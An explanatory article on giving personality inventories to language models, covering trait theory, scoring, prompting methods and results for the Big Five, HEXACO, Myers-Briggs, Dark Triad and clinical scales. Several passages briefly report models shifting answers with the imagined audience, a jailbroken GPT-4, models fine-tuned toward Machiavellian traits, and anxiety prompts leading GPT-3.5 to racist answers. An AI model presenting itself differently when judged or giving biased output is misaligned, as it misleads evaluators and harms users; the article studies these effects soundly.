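# Measuring personality in language models with psychological tests

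## Personality tests and how a language model is given one

To test a language model's personality, psychologists and computer scientists give it a questionnaire designed for people and score its answers as they would score a person's. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and produces new text piece by piece. Chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The questionnaires, which psychologists call inventories, consist of short statements, or items, about how someone tends to think, feel and act. The respondent rates how well each item describes them, and researchers combine the ratings into a profile of a handful of traits, such as extraversion. Researchers disagree about whether such a profile describes anything about the model, and understanding their disagreement requires knowing what the tests measure in people.

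### Traits, the Big Five and HEXACO

A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way, and individuals differ in their traits. Psychologists distinguish traits from states, such as fear during a storm, which pass quickly and have an outside cause. John, Naumann and Soto (2008) report in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* that laypeople make much the same distinction, and that they want to see a trait more often and in more situations than a state before they attribute it to someone. Some psychologists treat a trait as an inner cause of behavior. Others treat it as a summary of behavior that leaves the cause open, and in that sense a language model could have traits just by behaving regularly enough.

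The most widely used set of traits is based on the lexical hypothesis, the idea that if a difference between people matters in daily life, speakers will have a word for it. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert went through an unabridged Webster's dictionary and found 17,953 words for describing people, as Johnson (2023) recounts in *Five Strong and Recurrent Personality Factors*. They set aside words for passing states (frantic), value judgments (worthy) and features barely connected with personality (lean), which left about 4,500. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell cut these to 35 variables, largely because the statistical methods of the day could not handle more at a reasonable cost.

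Those statistics were factor analysis. Many people rate themselves, or someone they know, on every word. The researcher works out how closely the ratings of each pair of words rise and fall together across people, and looks for a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that would account for the pattern. Written out, the method treats a person's rating on word *i* as a weighted sum,

x_i = λ_i1 f_1 + λ_i2 f_2 + … + e_i

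where each *f* is the person's position on one factor, each λ (a "loading") is the strength of the link between word and factor, and *e* is whatever remains. Soto and John, in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, ran a close relative of this analysis on 1,000 internet volunteers. The item about being talkative had a loading of 0.74 on extraversion and no more than 0.11, in either direction, on any other factor.

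In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reanalyzed eight sets of ratings on variables from Cattell's list and found five factors and "nothing more of any consequence". Lewis Goldberg named them the Big Five in 1981. The early replications all used lists descended from Cattell's 35 variables, so the five factors could have been an accident of his choices. John and colleagues report that Goldberg tested this in 1990 with 1,710 adjectives and found the same five factors, and that self-ratings and peer ratings on a shorter list gave almost identical results.

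The Big Five traits are openness (curiosity, imagination, a taste for art), conscientiousness (order, diligence, reliability), extraversion (sociability, assertiveness, energy), agreeableness (compassion, respect, trust) and neuroticism (anxiety, low mood, volatile emotions). Each covers several narrower traits, called facets. The five describe how people in a population differ from one another. Researchers found them by comparing many respondents and could not have found them from one person's answers. This causes a problem when the respondent is one language model.

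Later lexical studies, which covered more languages, tended to find six factors. *The HEXACO–60* (Ashton and Lee, 2009) presents a short inventory for this six-trait model. The model's name abbreviates honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Three of the six closely match Big Five traits. Among 464 Canadian students who took both kinds of test, the paired scales for extraversion, conscientiousness and openness correlated at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.80 (1 means perfect agreement in ranking and spacing, and 0 means no linear relation).

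The other three HEXACO traits match the Big Five less closely. Emotionality covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality, but it leaves out the irritability and anger that usually belong to neuroticism, according to the SAPA Project, which collects personality data online. Anger instead falls at the low end of HEXACO agreeableness. As a result, emotionality has a correlation of only 0.53 with neuroticism, and the two agreeableness scales have a correlation of 0.57. Honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and freedom from greed, has no real counterpart in the Big Five. Its strongest correlation was with agreeableness, at 0.41, so a Big Five profile can miss much of the difference between a sincere respondent and a manipulative one.

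### Scoring an inventory

The BFI-2 has 60 items, 12 for each trait, and respondents rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreement with a forward-keyed item raises the trait score. Agreement with a reverse-keyed item lowers it, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 6 before averaging. Three of the extraversion items are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Item | Keying | Answer | Scored as |
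|---|---|---|---|
| Is talkative | forward | 4 | 4 |
| Is outgoing, sociable | forward | 5 | 5 |
| Tends to be quiet | reverse | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |

The score is (4 + 5 + 4) / 3, or 4.33. Interpreting it requires knowing how other people score. Soto and John's internet volunteers averaged 3.23 on the full extraversion scale with a standard deviation of 0.80, which would put 4.33 about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. The same volunteers averaged 3.68 on agreeableness and 3.92 on openness, so the midpoint of the scale is a poor estimate of the average person's score.

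Reverse-keyed items are meant to catch respondents who agree with everything, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. Each BFI-2 scale has as many reverse-keyed as forward-keyed items, so a respondent who answers 5 throughout scores exactly 3. The original Big Five Inventory (BFI), from 1991, controls for acquiescence less well. Its openness scale has eight forward-keyed items and two reverse-keyed ones, so the same respondent would score 4.2, the score of a very open-minded person.

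That older, 44-item BFI is among the inventories researchers have most readily given to models. *Humanizing LLMs*, a survey of the field by Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), also lists the IPIP-NEO, a free Big Five inventory of 300 items with shorter versions; HEXACO inventories of 60 and 100 items; and the 27-item Short Dark Triad, which covers Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, also on the list, uses forced choices to sort respondents into 16 types instead of placing them on continuous scales.

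### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if it measures consistently. Its items should be consistent with each other, so people who agree that they are talkative should tend to agree that they are outgoing. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this, approaches 1 as the items of a scale vary together more strongly. It ranged from 0.83 to 0.90 across the five traits of the BFI-2 and from 0.73 to 0.80 across the ten-item HEXACO scales. Scores should also be consistent over time. When 110 students repeated the BFI-2 after eight weeks, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.80 on average. Soto and John point out that a scale whose items all concern closely related behavior is more internally consistent but covers less of the trait.

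A measure can be reliable but wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the trait it is named after, and psychologists argue for it using several kinds of evidence.

Convergent validity means that different measures of the same trait agree. BFI-2 scores correlated at 0.72 on average with scores for the same traits on the NEO PI-R, a 240-item inventory that the students took about a week later. The average correlation with the original BFI was 0.92, but the BFI-2 shares items with it, so the comparison with the NEO PI-R is the more demanding test. Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits do not agree much. Correlations between different traits, such as BFI-2 extraversion and another inventory's conscientiousness, averaged 0.21 in absolute value.

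Criterion validity is a more demanding requirement, since the score has to predict something outside the questionnaire that theory connects with the trait. Human scores do this only modestly, so the human standard for judging a model's scores is low on this point. *Big five personality traits and performance* (2022) pooled 54 meta-analyses covering 554,778 people and found a correlation of 0.19 between conscientiousness and performance, with the other traits at around 0.10. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in performance. Even these figures may be too high. Kepes and McDaniel (2015), in *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance*, estimated that the published correlation with job performance is about 30 percent too high, mainly because small effects tend to go unpublished.

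### Putting the questions to a model

A language model begins as a base model, which developers train only to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A base model continues whatever document it receives, so its answers to a questionnaire could resemble those of many different people. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which uses examples of good replies and judgments of the model's own replies. Much of a chatbot's recognizable manner comes from this stage. Whoever deploys the assistant can then add a system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the conversation and often sets a role or tone.

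Chance also plays a part in the answers. To pick each token, the software divides the model's raw score *z* for every candidate by a number called the temperature, *T*, and converts the results into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely candidate, and at zero the software always picks that candidate. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives the answer "4" a probability of 60 percent and "5" a probability of 40 percent. Repeated runs will return a mixture of 4s and 5s. At temperature zero they will all return 4, and a tester who sees only those results might think 4 is much more probable than it is.

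A tester can give the model the whole questionnaire at once or start a new conversation for each item. Giving it all at once resembles the paper form, but each answer becomes part of the text from which the model produces the next, so early answers can influence later ones. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) tested 18 models with a separate conversation for each item, so that neither the order nor the content of the other items could affect an answer. The model cannot see its earlier ratings in this setup, so any consistency across items cannot result from copying them.

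The most obvious way to get a model's answer is to let it write a reply and pick out the number. This matches how people use chatbots and works with any model, but the reply may be a refusal or a discussion with no number in it. Serapio-García and colleagues instead compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the permitted answers, "1" to "5", as the next piece of text, and recorded the most likely one. This method always yields an answer, even from a base model that would not reliably write one in the right format. But it also records a choice when the model might have declined to answer. Many commercial services do not reveal the probabilities it requires, and it is poorly suited to models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

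The last decision is whether to include a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a described character. Serapio-García and colleagues assembled each of their prompts from such an instruction, a short biography, an item with a phrase to introduce it, and the list of permitted answers. A prompt on that pattern, with invented content, looks like this:

> Answer the question below as the person in this description would: "I repair bicycles for a living. I grew up by the sea, and my sister teaches chemistry." Here is a statement: "I am talkative." How well does it fit you? Reply with one number only, where 1 means it does not fit at all, 2 means it fits poorly, 3 means you are in between, 4 means it fits fairly well, and 5 means it fits perfectly.

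Without its first sentence and the biography, the same text becomes a test with no persona.

Serapio-García and colleagues gave every item in 1,250 versions, combining 50 biographies with different introductory phrases and answer lists. Reliability and validity coefficients are calculated from many respondents whose scores differ, and one model is only one respondent, so they treated each version of the prompt as a separate person. But the model was told to match a biography every time it answered. The coefficients therefore describe how it answers when playing assigned characters, and applying them to a model with no assigned character requires further argument.

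### Default character, assigned character and simulated people

Researchers ask models personality questions for different purposes. The prompts can look so alike that it is easy to apply a result obtained for one purpose to another where it does not hold.

A test of a model's default character is meant to show what the assistant is like when it hasn't been told to play someone else. If the test is valid, a high neuroticism score is a finding about the model. In a test of an assigned character, researchers first tell the model to play someone, such as a shy and anxious accountant, and then use the inventory to check whether the portrayal comes through. A high neuroticism score in this case shows that the model followed its instructions, but doesn't reveal its default character.

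Survey researchers instead prompt a model with the age, occupation or politics of many different people, hoping its answers will reproduce those of a human sample. They judge the result against real respondents' answers. A perfect match would make the model a useful substitute for a survey panel, but it would not measure the model's own character. Dong and colleagues treat the simulation of people as a separate topic from the measurement of models. Only tests of a model's default character or an assigned one are relevant to whether a questionnaire score describes the model that produced it.

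### Four kinds of personality data

Questionnaire answers are one of several sources of evidence about personality. The psychologist David Funder distinguished self-reports, reports by others, observed behavior and life outcomes. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this classification to AI.

Self-report is what a respondent says about itself, which for a model means its questionnaire answers. Zhao and colleagues write that most studies of models rely on self-report because questionnaires are easy to administer in bulk.

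An observer rating is a trait judgment by someone else. With people, the observer is typically a friend or partner who fills in the same inventory about the person, and the two sets of ratings agree fairly well. Self-ratings and peer ratings on the BFI-2 correlated at 0.56 on average. For the HEXACO traits, Ashton and Lee found correlations between 0.47 and 0.62 among pairs of acquaintances who had typically known each other for three years. With a language model, the observer is a human reader or a second model that judges transcripts of the model's conversations, so the rating can reflect only what came up in them.

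Behavioral observation records what the respondent does. For people, these records are expensive and incomplete, and people act differently when they know someone is watching. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, leave complete logs as they work. Zhao and colleagues gathered 345,667 of these logs from public sources.

Life outcomes are the records a person accumulates, such as a work history or a medical record. This category is the hardest to apply to a language model, because a model has no career or health. The nearest equivalent might be a record of the complaints, the incidents and the tasks it completed or failed after a company began using it.

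## What general personality inventories report about models

Researchers began with self-report inventories, which at first they had to adapt because many early models could not reliably answer multiple-choice questions. In *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022) put 50 Big Five statements to models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, collected free-text replies, and used a second model to classify them by trait. They expected the replies to reflect the models' training data, so they measured that data in the same way.

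Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, gave GPT-3 a HEXACO inventory and found scores similar to those of human samples, though honesty-humility was somewhat higher and emotionality somewhat lower. The profile also changed with temperature. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023), a review of the field, reports that GPT-3 scored higher on anxiety and on unwillingness to manipulate at higher temperatures.

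### The Machine Personality Inventory and PsychoBench

Jiang, Xu and colleagues turned public-domain Big Five items into a test for models, the Machine Personality Inventory, in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*. Each item addresses the model directly ("You love to help others") and offers five lettered options, from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". The inventory has a 120-item version and a version with about 1,000 items. Jiang and colleagues gave the shorter version to six models at temperature zero and compared the results with answers from 619,150 people.

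They argued that an average score is weak evidence of a trait. A respondent who is consistently agreeable should answer all the agreeableness items in much the same way once the scorer has flipped the reverse-keyed ones. So they also calculated the standard deviation of each respondent's scored answers within a trait, shown here in parentheses for four of the models:

| Respondent | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism |
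|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 2.17 (1.82) | 2.83 (1.99) | 3.83 (1.82) |
| T0++ | 4.39 (1.01) | 4.33 (0.47) | 1.57 (0.73) |
| Alpaca | 3.50 (0.87) | 3.75 (0.97) | 2.75 (0.88) |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.58 (1.22) | 3.83 (1.52) | 3.12 (1.69) |
| People (average) | 3.66 (1.02) | 3.60 (0.99) | 2.80 (1.03) |

BART's conscientiousness score of 2.83 has a standard deviation of 1.99, so it can't be read as the score of a slightly disorganized person. The largest possible standard deviation on a five-point scale is about 2, which occurs when half the scored answers are 1 and half are 5. A model that picked the same extreme option for every item would produce nearly that result.

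Jiang and colleagues concluded that Alpaca and GPT-3.5 were as consistent as people. Their figures support this for Alpaca but not for GPT-3.5, whose standard deviations ranged from 1.22 to 1.76 across the five traits, compared with 0.99 to 1.06 for people. T0++ gave the most distinctive answers, scoring high on agreeableness and conscientiousness and very low on neuroticism. Unlike BART, it had been instruction-tuned, a form of post-training.

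*Who is ChatGPT?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a wider battery called PsychoBench, whose 13 scales cover personality traits, relationships, motivation and emotional abilities. The shortest scale has 8 items, and the longest, an inventory of vocational interests, has 164. Huang and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and also tested GPT-4 with a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safety training.

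*Personality testing of Large Language Models* (Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić, 2023) reports that practically all the models scored above the human samples on openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, and also on a scale for socially desirable answers. The jailbroken GPT-4 was closer to the human profile. The human figures came from earlier studies that sampled different groups for different scales, such as 470 American psychology students for one and 1,464 working adults for another, so they don't describe a single population.

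*AI Psychometrics*, by Max Pellert and colleagues, describes the Big Five profiles of six quite different English-language models as "surprisingly homogeneous", although scores varied considerably with the language of the test.

### The recurring profile

More recent models have followed the T0++ pattern on the Big Five. Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, gave the 44-item BFI to three OpenAI models 20 times each. The last column below gives GPT-5's distance from the human mean in human standard deviations.

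| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People (SD) | GPT-5 vs. people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 (0.66) | +1.1 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 (0.73) | +1.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 (0.90) | −0.1 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 (0.72) | +0.8 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 (0.88) | −1.1 |

If human scores followed a bell curve, GPT-5 would score higher than about 94 percent of people on conscientiousness and about 80 percent on agreeableness, and lower than about 85 percent on neuroticism. None of these scores would be strange in a person, but all three models differ from the human average in the flattering direction and by similar amounts, except that GPT-5 scores higher on conscientiousness than the other two.

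Each model's scores varied little over the 20 runs, with standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.39. Sakai and colleagues take this as a sign of a stable personality because the standard deviations for humans are much larger. But the human figures measure how much people differ from each other, so the proper comparison would be with one person taking the test 20 times.

HEXACO inventories add high honesty-humility to the profile. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024), GPT-4 averaged 4.63 on this trait, compared with 3.58 for the human sample. It also scored higher than the human sample on agreeableness (4.05 against 3.24) and conscientiousness (4.49 against 3.70). Its emotionality score was close to the human one (3.25 against 3.28). Emotionality overlaps only partly with neuroticism, so this result is consistent with the low neuroticism scores. *On the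 Psychology of GPT-4* (2024) also reports very high honesty-humility, between 4.30 and 4.69 depending on temperature, but only 8 of 150 attempts produced a usable set of answers.

Bodroža and colleagues tested seven models twice, a few days apart, on both the BFI-2 and the 100-item HEXACO. They counted a score as unusual if it was more than one standard deviation from the human mean. On the BFI-2, only two of the 35 averages were unusual, GPT-4o's conscientiousness and Llama 3's agreeableness, and each passed the threshold by 0.01. On the HEXACO, five of the seven models were unusually high on honesty-humility and six on agreeableness.

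Part of the difference comes from the human samples. GPT-4 scored almost the same on HEXACO agreeableness in this study (4.07) as in *Cognitive phantoms*, but the human mean was lower (2.78, compared with 3.24). GPT-4 therefore scored about 1.3 points above the human mean in this study and about 0.8 points above it in *Cognitive phantoms*.

Low neuroticism is the least well-supported part of the profile. GPT-4o's neuroticism score averaged 1.98 in Sakai and colleagues' study and 3.04 in Bodroža and colleagues' study, where the human mean was 3.07. Its agreeableness and conscientiousness scores differed by at most 0.1 points between the two studies.

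### Models and settings that depart from it

The largest of the 2026 surveys found high neuroticism in almost all its models on the Eysenck Personality Inventory, a yes-or-no test of extraversion and neuroticism. The survey, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026), gave 11 inventories in Russian to 22 models, with three runs at each temperature setting. The models included several from the GPT-5 series, DeepSeek-V4, Gemma 4 and two Russian systems, but not Claude or Gemini. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6-Luna scored lowest on neuroticism. On extraversion, 12 models scored as introverted and 10 as extraverted. On Cattell's 16PF, which measures 16 narrower traits, the models' average score for warmth was low, at 39 on a scale from 0 to 100.

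The inventories and the language differ from those in the other studies, and a yes-or-no format records a slight leaning as a full endorsement, so these results are not enough to conclude that newer models have become anxious and cold. Fedorinina and colleagues also rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 100, which makes inventories easier to compare but does not show how people would score on the same items.

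Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, compared six small open models: Llama 3, Mistral, MythoMax, Gemma, Qwen and StripedHyena. They gave each model the BFI-2 at 21 temperatures between 0 and 2, and took one answer per item at each temperature. The models differed significantly on every trait except neuroticism. Pooled across models, higher temperatures went with lower neuroticism (a correlation of −0.59) and higher extraversion (0.50). The other three traits did not change significantly with temperature.

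These temperature effects may have little bearing on ordinary use. Sakai and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o and found that average scores hardly changed. Fedorinina and colleagues found BFI-2 scores very stable over a similar range. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou went up to 2 and report that answers became unstable somewhere above 0.5. Answers picked at random average 3 on every trait, so noise alone can shift a score toward the midpoint.

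They then grouped the models by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each model in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the differences within groups. Gemma and Mistral ended up together, and Llama 3 was placed next to StripedHyena. Qwen and StripedHyena were the least alike. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou suggest that architecture shapes the profiles, particularly the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others. Their results cast some doubt on this, because Llama 3 and Mistral use the same type of attention but fell into different clusters. The six models also differ in training data and post-training, and the researchers acknowledge that the study cannot separate these causes.

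Instructions are another source of disagreement, and they make it unclear whether these surveys measure a default character at all. Bodroža and colleagues told the models to pretend to be human. The prompts in the six-model study and the Russian survey also cast the model as a human taking a test.

*Assessing the nature of large language models* (Speed, 2023) explains why researchers ask models to pretend that they are not AIs. GPT-3.5 would complete personality tests only after such a request. When asked what it was doing, it sometimes replied that it had created a persona from positive human traits, and sometimes that it was answering as a human would. By August 2023, it was refusing the request. A score obtained this way describes a loosely specified human character whose details the model has to fill in. An average human is more neurotic than the even-tempered assistant most users meet,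 which might explain some of the higher neuroticism scores.

### Myers-Briggs types

Katharine Cook Briggs and her daughter Isabel Briggs Myers based the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator on Carl Jung's theory of personality. As *Machine Mindset* (2023) explains, it sorts people on four either-or dimensions: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. This gives 16 types, each named with one letter per dimension, such as INTJ (N stands for intuition).

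Each letter comes from a continuous score divided at a cut point. Suppose extraversion runs from 0 to 100 and the cut is at 50. People who score 49 and 51 get different letters despite being nearly identical, while people who score 51 and 95 get the same one. Anyone near the cut can also change type by answering a few questions differently on another day. If a person had an 85 percent chance of keeping each letter on a retest, and the four letters were independent, the chance of keeping the whole type would be 0.85⁴, or about 52 percent.

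Two standard criticisms of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator are that it has low retest reliability and that its results do not relate to other measures of personality or behavior. *From multimodal features to behavioural inferences*, a study of human-robot interaction, repeats the second. Computer scientists still use the indicator, partly for convenience. *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026) acknowledges the criticism but prefers four two-way categories to five continuous scores because they are easier to evaluate.

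An early application to chatbots, *Do LLMs Possess a Personality?* (2023), typed ChatGPT as ENTJ and GPT-4 as INTJ. Some smaller models in the study, such as Bloom and one version of Baichuan, scored near the cut points, so their four-letter types mean little.

Heston and Gillette (2025), in *Large Language Models Demonstrate Distinct Personality Profiles*, gave four models from April 2024 both a free equivalent of the Myers-Briggs test and a Big Five inventory, 15 times each. They left out ChatGPT-4 because it kept refusing to answer. Both tests measure extraversion, so their results should roughly agree:

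| Model | Runs typed as extraverted | Big Five extraversion, mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 53% | 51.2 (10.6) |
| Grok | 40% | 68.4 (19.5) |
| Gemini Advanced | 13% | 42.5 (12.0) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 73.5 (22.1) |

Claude 3 Opus came out as INTJ, an introverted type, in every run of the type test, but it had the highest Big Five extraversion score of the four models. ChatGPT-3.5, the only model whose usual type was extraverted, had the second-lowest. Heston and Gillette suggest that tests designed for people may not transfer to models. Their type results for Gemini are also inconsistent, because they report a sensing type in 60 percent of runs but INFJ, an intuitive type, in 9 of 15.

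Gemini Advanced was the only model without a flattering Big Five profile. It scored 68.7 on agreeableness, while the other three models scored between 93 and 95, and it had the lowest score on conscientiousness. But two months later, Bodroža and colleagues found that a Gemini model scored about half a point above the human mean on both traits. They used a different version of Gemini and a different inventory, so the low scores might not be typical of Google's models.

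### What could produce a flattering profile

A survey of default scores describes how a model answers certain items under certain instructions. It can show that the answers differ from people's or from another model's, but it can't identify the cause, because several causes would produce the same agreeable, conscientious profile.

Developers train assistants to be helpful, polite and careful, and a model's answers might describe those habits accurately. If so, its scores should match its behavior in other situations. But the model could also have learned which answers make a respondent look good, or it could be reproducing answers from discussions of the test in its training data. It might also favor certain response options regardless of the item. In any of these last three cases, a high agreeableness score may not predict how the model will treat a user.

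Adding more questionnaires does not easily settle whether models' prosocial scores are genuine. Bodroža and colleagues argue that they probably are, because most models scored in the normal range on a scale that detects people who exaggerate their cooperativeness and warmth. But that scale is also a self-report, and a model could answer it the same way it answers the other questionnaires.

Fedorinina and colleagues obtained a different result with the Eysenck inventory's lie scale, on which 18 of 22 models had elevated scores. Its items cover small faults that nearly everyone has, such as gossiping, on the assumption that anyone who denies them all is being dishonest. But a language model's answer that it has never gossiped may be true.

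## Dark-trait scales and clinical questionnaires

The Big Five and HEXACO describe ordinary differences between people. Researchers have also given models scales for antisocial traits and questionnaires that clinicians use to screen patients for anxiety, depression and other disorders. Many of the items concern things like trouble with the police or the past two weeks of the respondent's life, so it is often unclear what a truthful answer from a language model would be. Some researchers have nonetheless presented high scores as alarming.

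### Dark Triad scores

The Dark Triad consists of Machiavellianism (cynical, strategic manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and a need for admiration) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsivity). Psychologists measure all three as traits that everyone has to some degree, and a high score is not a diagnosis. The Short Dark Triad has nine statements for each trait, which respondents rate from 1 to 5. Paraphrased examples are "It is smart to remember things you can use against someone later" for Machiavellianism, "People naturally look to me to lead" for narcissism, and "Revenge should be fast and painful" for psychopathy. Researchers also use the 12-item Dirty Dozen and longer scales for single traits.

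The best-known early results come from Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*. They presented each item's five answer options in all 120 possible orders and sampled three answers per order, so that no single order could determine the score. The human averages used for comparison combine ten studies with 7,863 participants.

| Respondent | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
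|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.13 | 3.02 | 2.93 |
| InstructGPT | 3.54 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.26 | 3.34 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4 | 3.19 | 3.37 | 1.85 |
| Llama 2 (7B, chat) | 3.31 | 3.36 | 2.69 |
| People (SD) | 2.96 (0.65) | 2.97 (0.61) | 2.09 (0.63) |

Every score except GPT-4's score for psychopathy is above the human average. Li and colleagues concluded that models commonly have dark personality patterns. They also concluded that safety training had not removed these patterns, because InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3 on Machiavellianism and narcissism.

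Their figures support a milder conclusion. Only GPT-3's psychopathy score is more than one human standard deviation above the human average, and all three of GPT-3's scores are close to 3, the average that random answers would produce. People score so low on psychopathy that someone answering at random would look like a fairly severe case. Among the later models, psychopathy scores fell steadily from InstructGPT to GPT-4, as they would if safety training were working.

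The higher Machiavellianism scores may partly reflect how the items are worded. Several Machiavellianism items are general maxims about what is wise, while most psychopathy items describe the respondent's own conduct. An assistant might accept a cynical maxim as practical advice but still reject a statement that it has been cruel.

GPT-4's scores also differed greatly between studies. *On the Psychology of GPT-4* reports a Machiavellianism score between 1.65 and 2.00, depending on temperature, more than a point below the 3.19 that Li and colleagues found. Narcissism rose from 2.83 at temperature 0 to 3.85 at temperature 1, from just below the human average to well above it. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) used the same pool of human data as Li and colleagues but placed GPT-4 below the human average. Most models in that comparison answered the items for a single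 trait inconsistently, so their averages are weak evidence of any trait.

Newer models mostly score near or below the human averages. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) reports baseline scores of 2.73 for Machiavellianism, 2.65 for narcissism and 2.16 for psychopathy. The researchers then fine-tuned models to express the dark traits, and the Machiavellian version scored 4.22 on Machiavellianism, so the low baseline was not due to an inability to agree with such statements.

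In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including Grok 4.3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. They used TRAIT, a test built for language models, and scored each model by how often it chose a high-trait response across about 1,000 situations per trait. The median score was highest for Machiavellianism and lower for narcissism. Psychopathy scores were mostly close to zero, although Mistral Large 3's was relatively high. The study had no human scores for comparison, so it cannot show whether the models are less Machiavellian than people.

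Psychopathy was the lowest of the three traits in all these studies except *On the Psychology of GPT-4*, where Machiavellianism was lower. People also score lowest on psychopathy, so we learn little about models from the ordering alone.

### Why a low dark-trait score is hard to interpret

Developers train assistants to refuse to help with manipulation and to disapprove of cruelty. Disagreeing with a questionnaire item that praises revenge is an example of that trained behavior. Because a questionnaire records only what the model says, this training would lower the model's dark-trait score even if it had changed only how the model talks about revenge.

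Some items also depend on a personal history, as the lie-scale items about gossiping do. The Short Dark Triad includes a statement about never having been in trouble with the law, and a model can truthfully agree with it without having shown any self-control.

Dark traits are also hard to measure by self-report because a manipulative respondent has good reason to deny being manipulative. Psychologists try to reduce this problem by promising anonymity. Popa and colleagues similarly told the models that their answers were private and that nobody would judge them. It is unclear whether such a promise affects a model as it would a person, but the models' answers did change with the imagined audience. Most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism when the prompt described a job selection for a psychological treatment center.

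### What a clinical cut-off means

Clinical questionnaires, unlike trait inventories, have cut-offs, scores above which a clinician should look more closely. A typical one is the GAD-7, a screening test for generalized anxiety disorder. Patients rate how often seven problems, such as uncontrollable worry, have bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Totals of 5, 10 and 15 mark the start of the mild, moderate and severe ranges.

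To choose a cut-off, researchers give the questionnaire to a large group of people whom clinicians also interview, and look for the score that best separates those with the disorder from those without it. The separation is never perfect. Suppose a cut-off catches 90 percent of people who have a disorder but also flags 20 percent of those who do not. In a group of 100 patients, 10 of whom have the disorder, it will correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag 18, so only a third of the people above the cut-off have the disorder.

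For this reason, a high score leads to an interview before any diagnosis. The clinician asks how long the symptoms have lasted and whether they cause serious distress or interfere with work and relationships. The clinician also considers other explanations, such as a thyroid problem.

A language model does not meet these conditions. The norm group consists of people, and nobody can check whether the cut-off separates disordered models from healthy ones, because there is no independent diagnosis to compare it with. A model has no job or family life for anxiety to disrupt, though researchers could test whether a "distressed" model does its tasks worse. A model starting a new conversation with the memory feature off also has no past two weeks to describe.

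### Early clinical tests and induced anxiety

Speed, who had asked GPT-3.5 to pretend it was not an AI, also gave it a self-esteem inventory and the MMPI-2. The MMPI-2 is a clinical inventory with 10 main scales and 8 that check whether the answers are usable, and typing in its items took over three and a half hours. GPT-3.5 answered as though it had low self-esteem and pronounced dissociation from reality, though its replies sounded upbeat and helpful. Speed wrote that such results would suggest poor mental health in a human. Scores also varied considerably across sessions, which Speed took as evidence against a human-like personality. A second attempt at the MMPI-2 ended at item 190 because GPT-3.5 kept refusing to answer.

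Li and colleagues got much more positive results with two well-being scales. GPT-3.5, which came out as troubled in the other study, scored high, and GPT-4 fell in the "extremely satisfied" range for satisfaction with life. Li and colleagues told both models that they were taking a test and had to answer, but did not ask them to pretend to be human. The two studies also used different scales, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

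*PHDGPT* (De Duro, Improta and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Julian Coda-Forno and colleagues deliberately changed GPT-3.5's anxiety score. They first gave the model the State-Trait Inventory for Cognitive and Somatic Anxiety, which covers anxious thoughts and bodily symptoms and uses a four-point scale. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.221 points higher than people. They then used prompts designed to induce anxiety or happiness, and the scores changed accordingly. After the anxiety prompts, GPT-3.5 also made different decisions and gave more biased answers, including racist ones, than after the happiness prompts.

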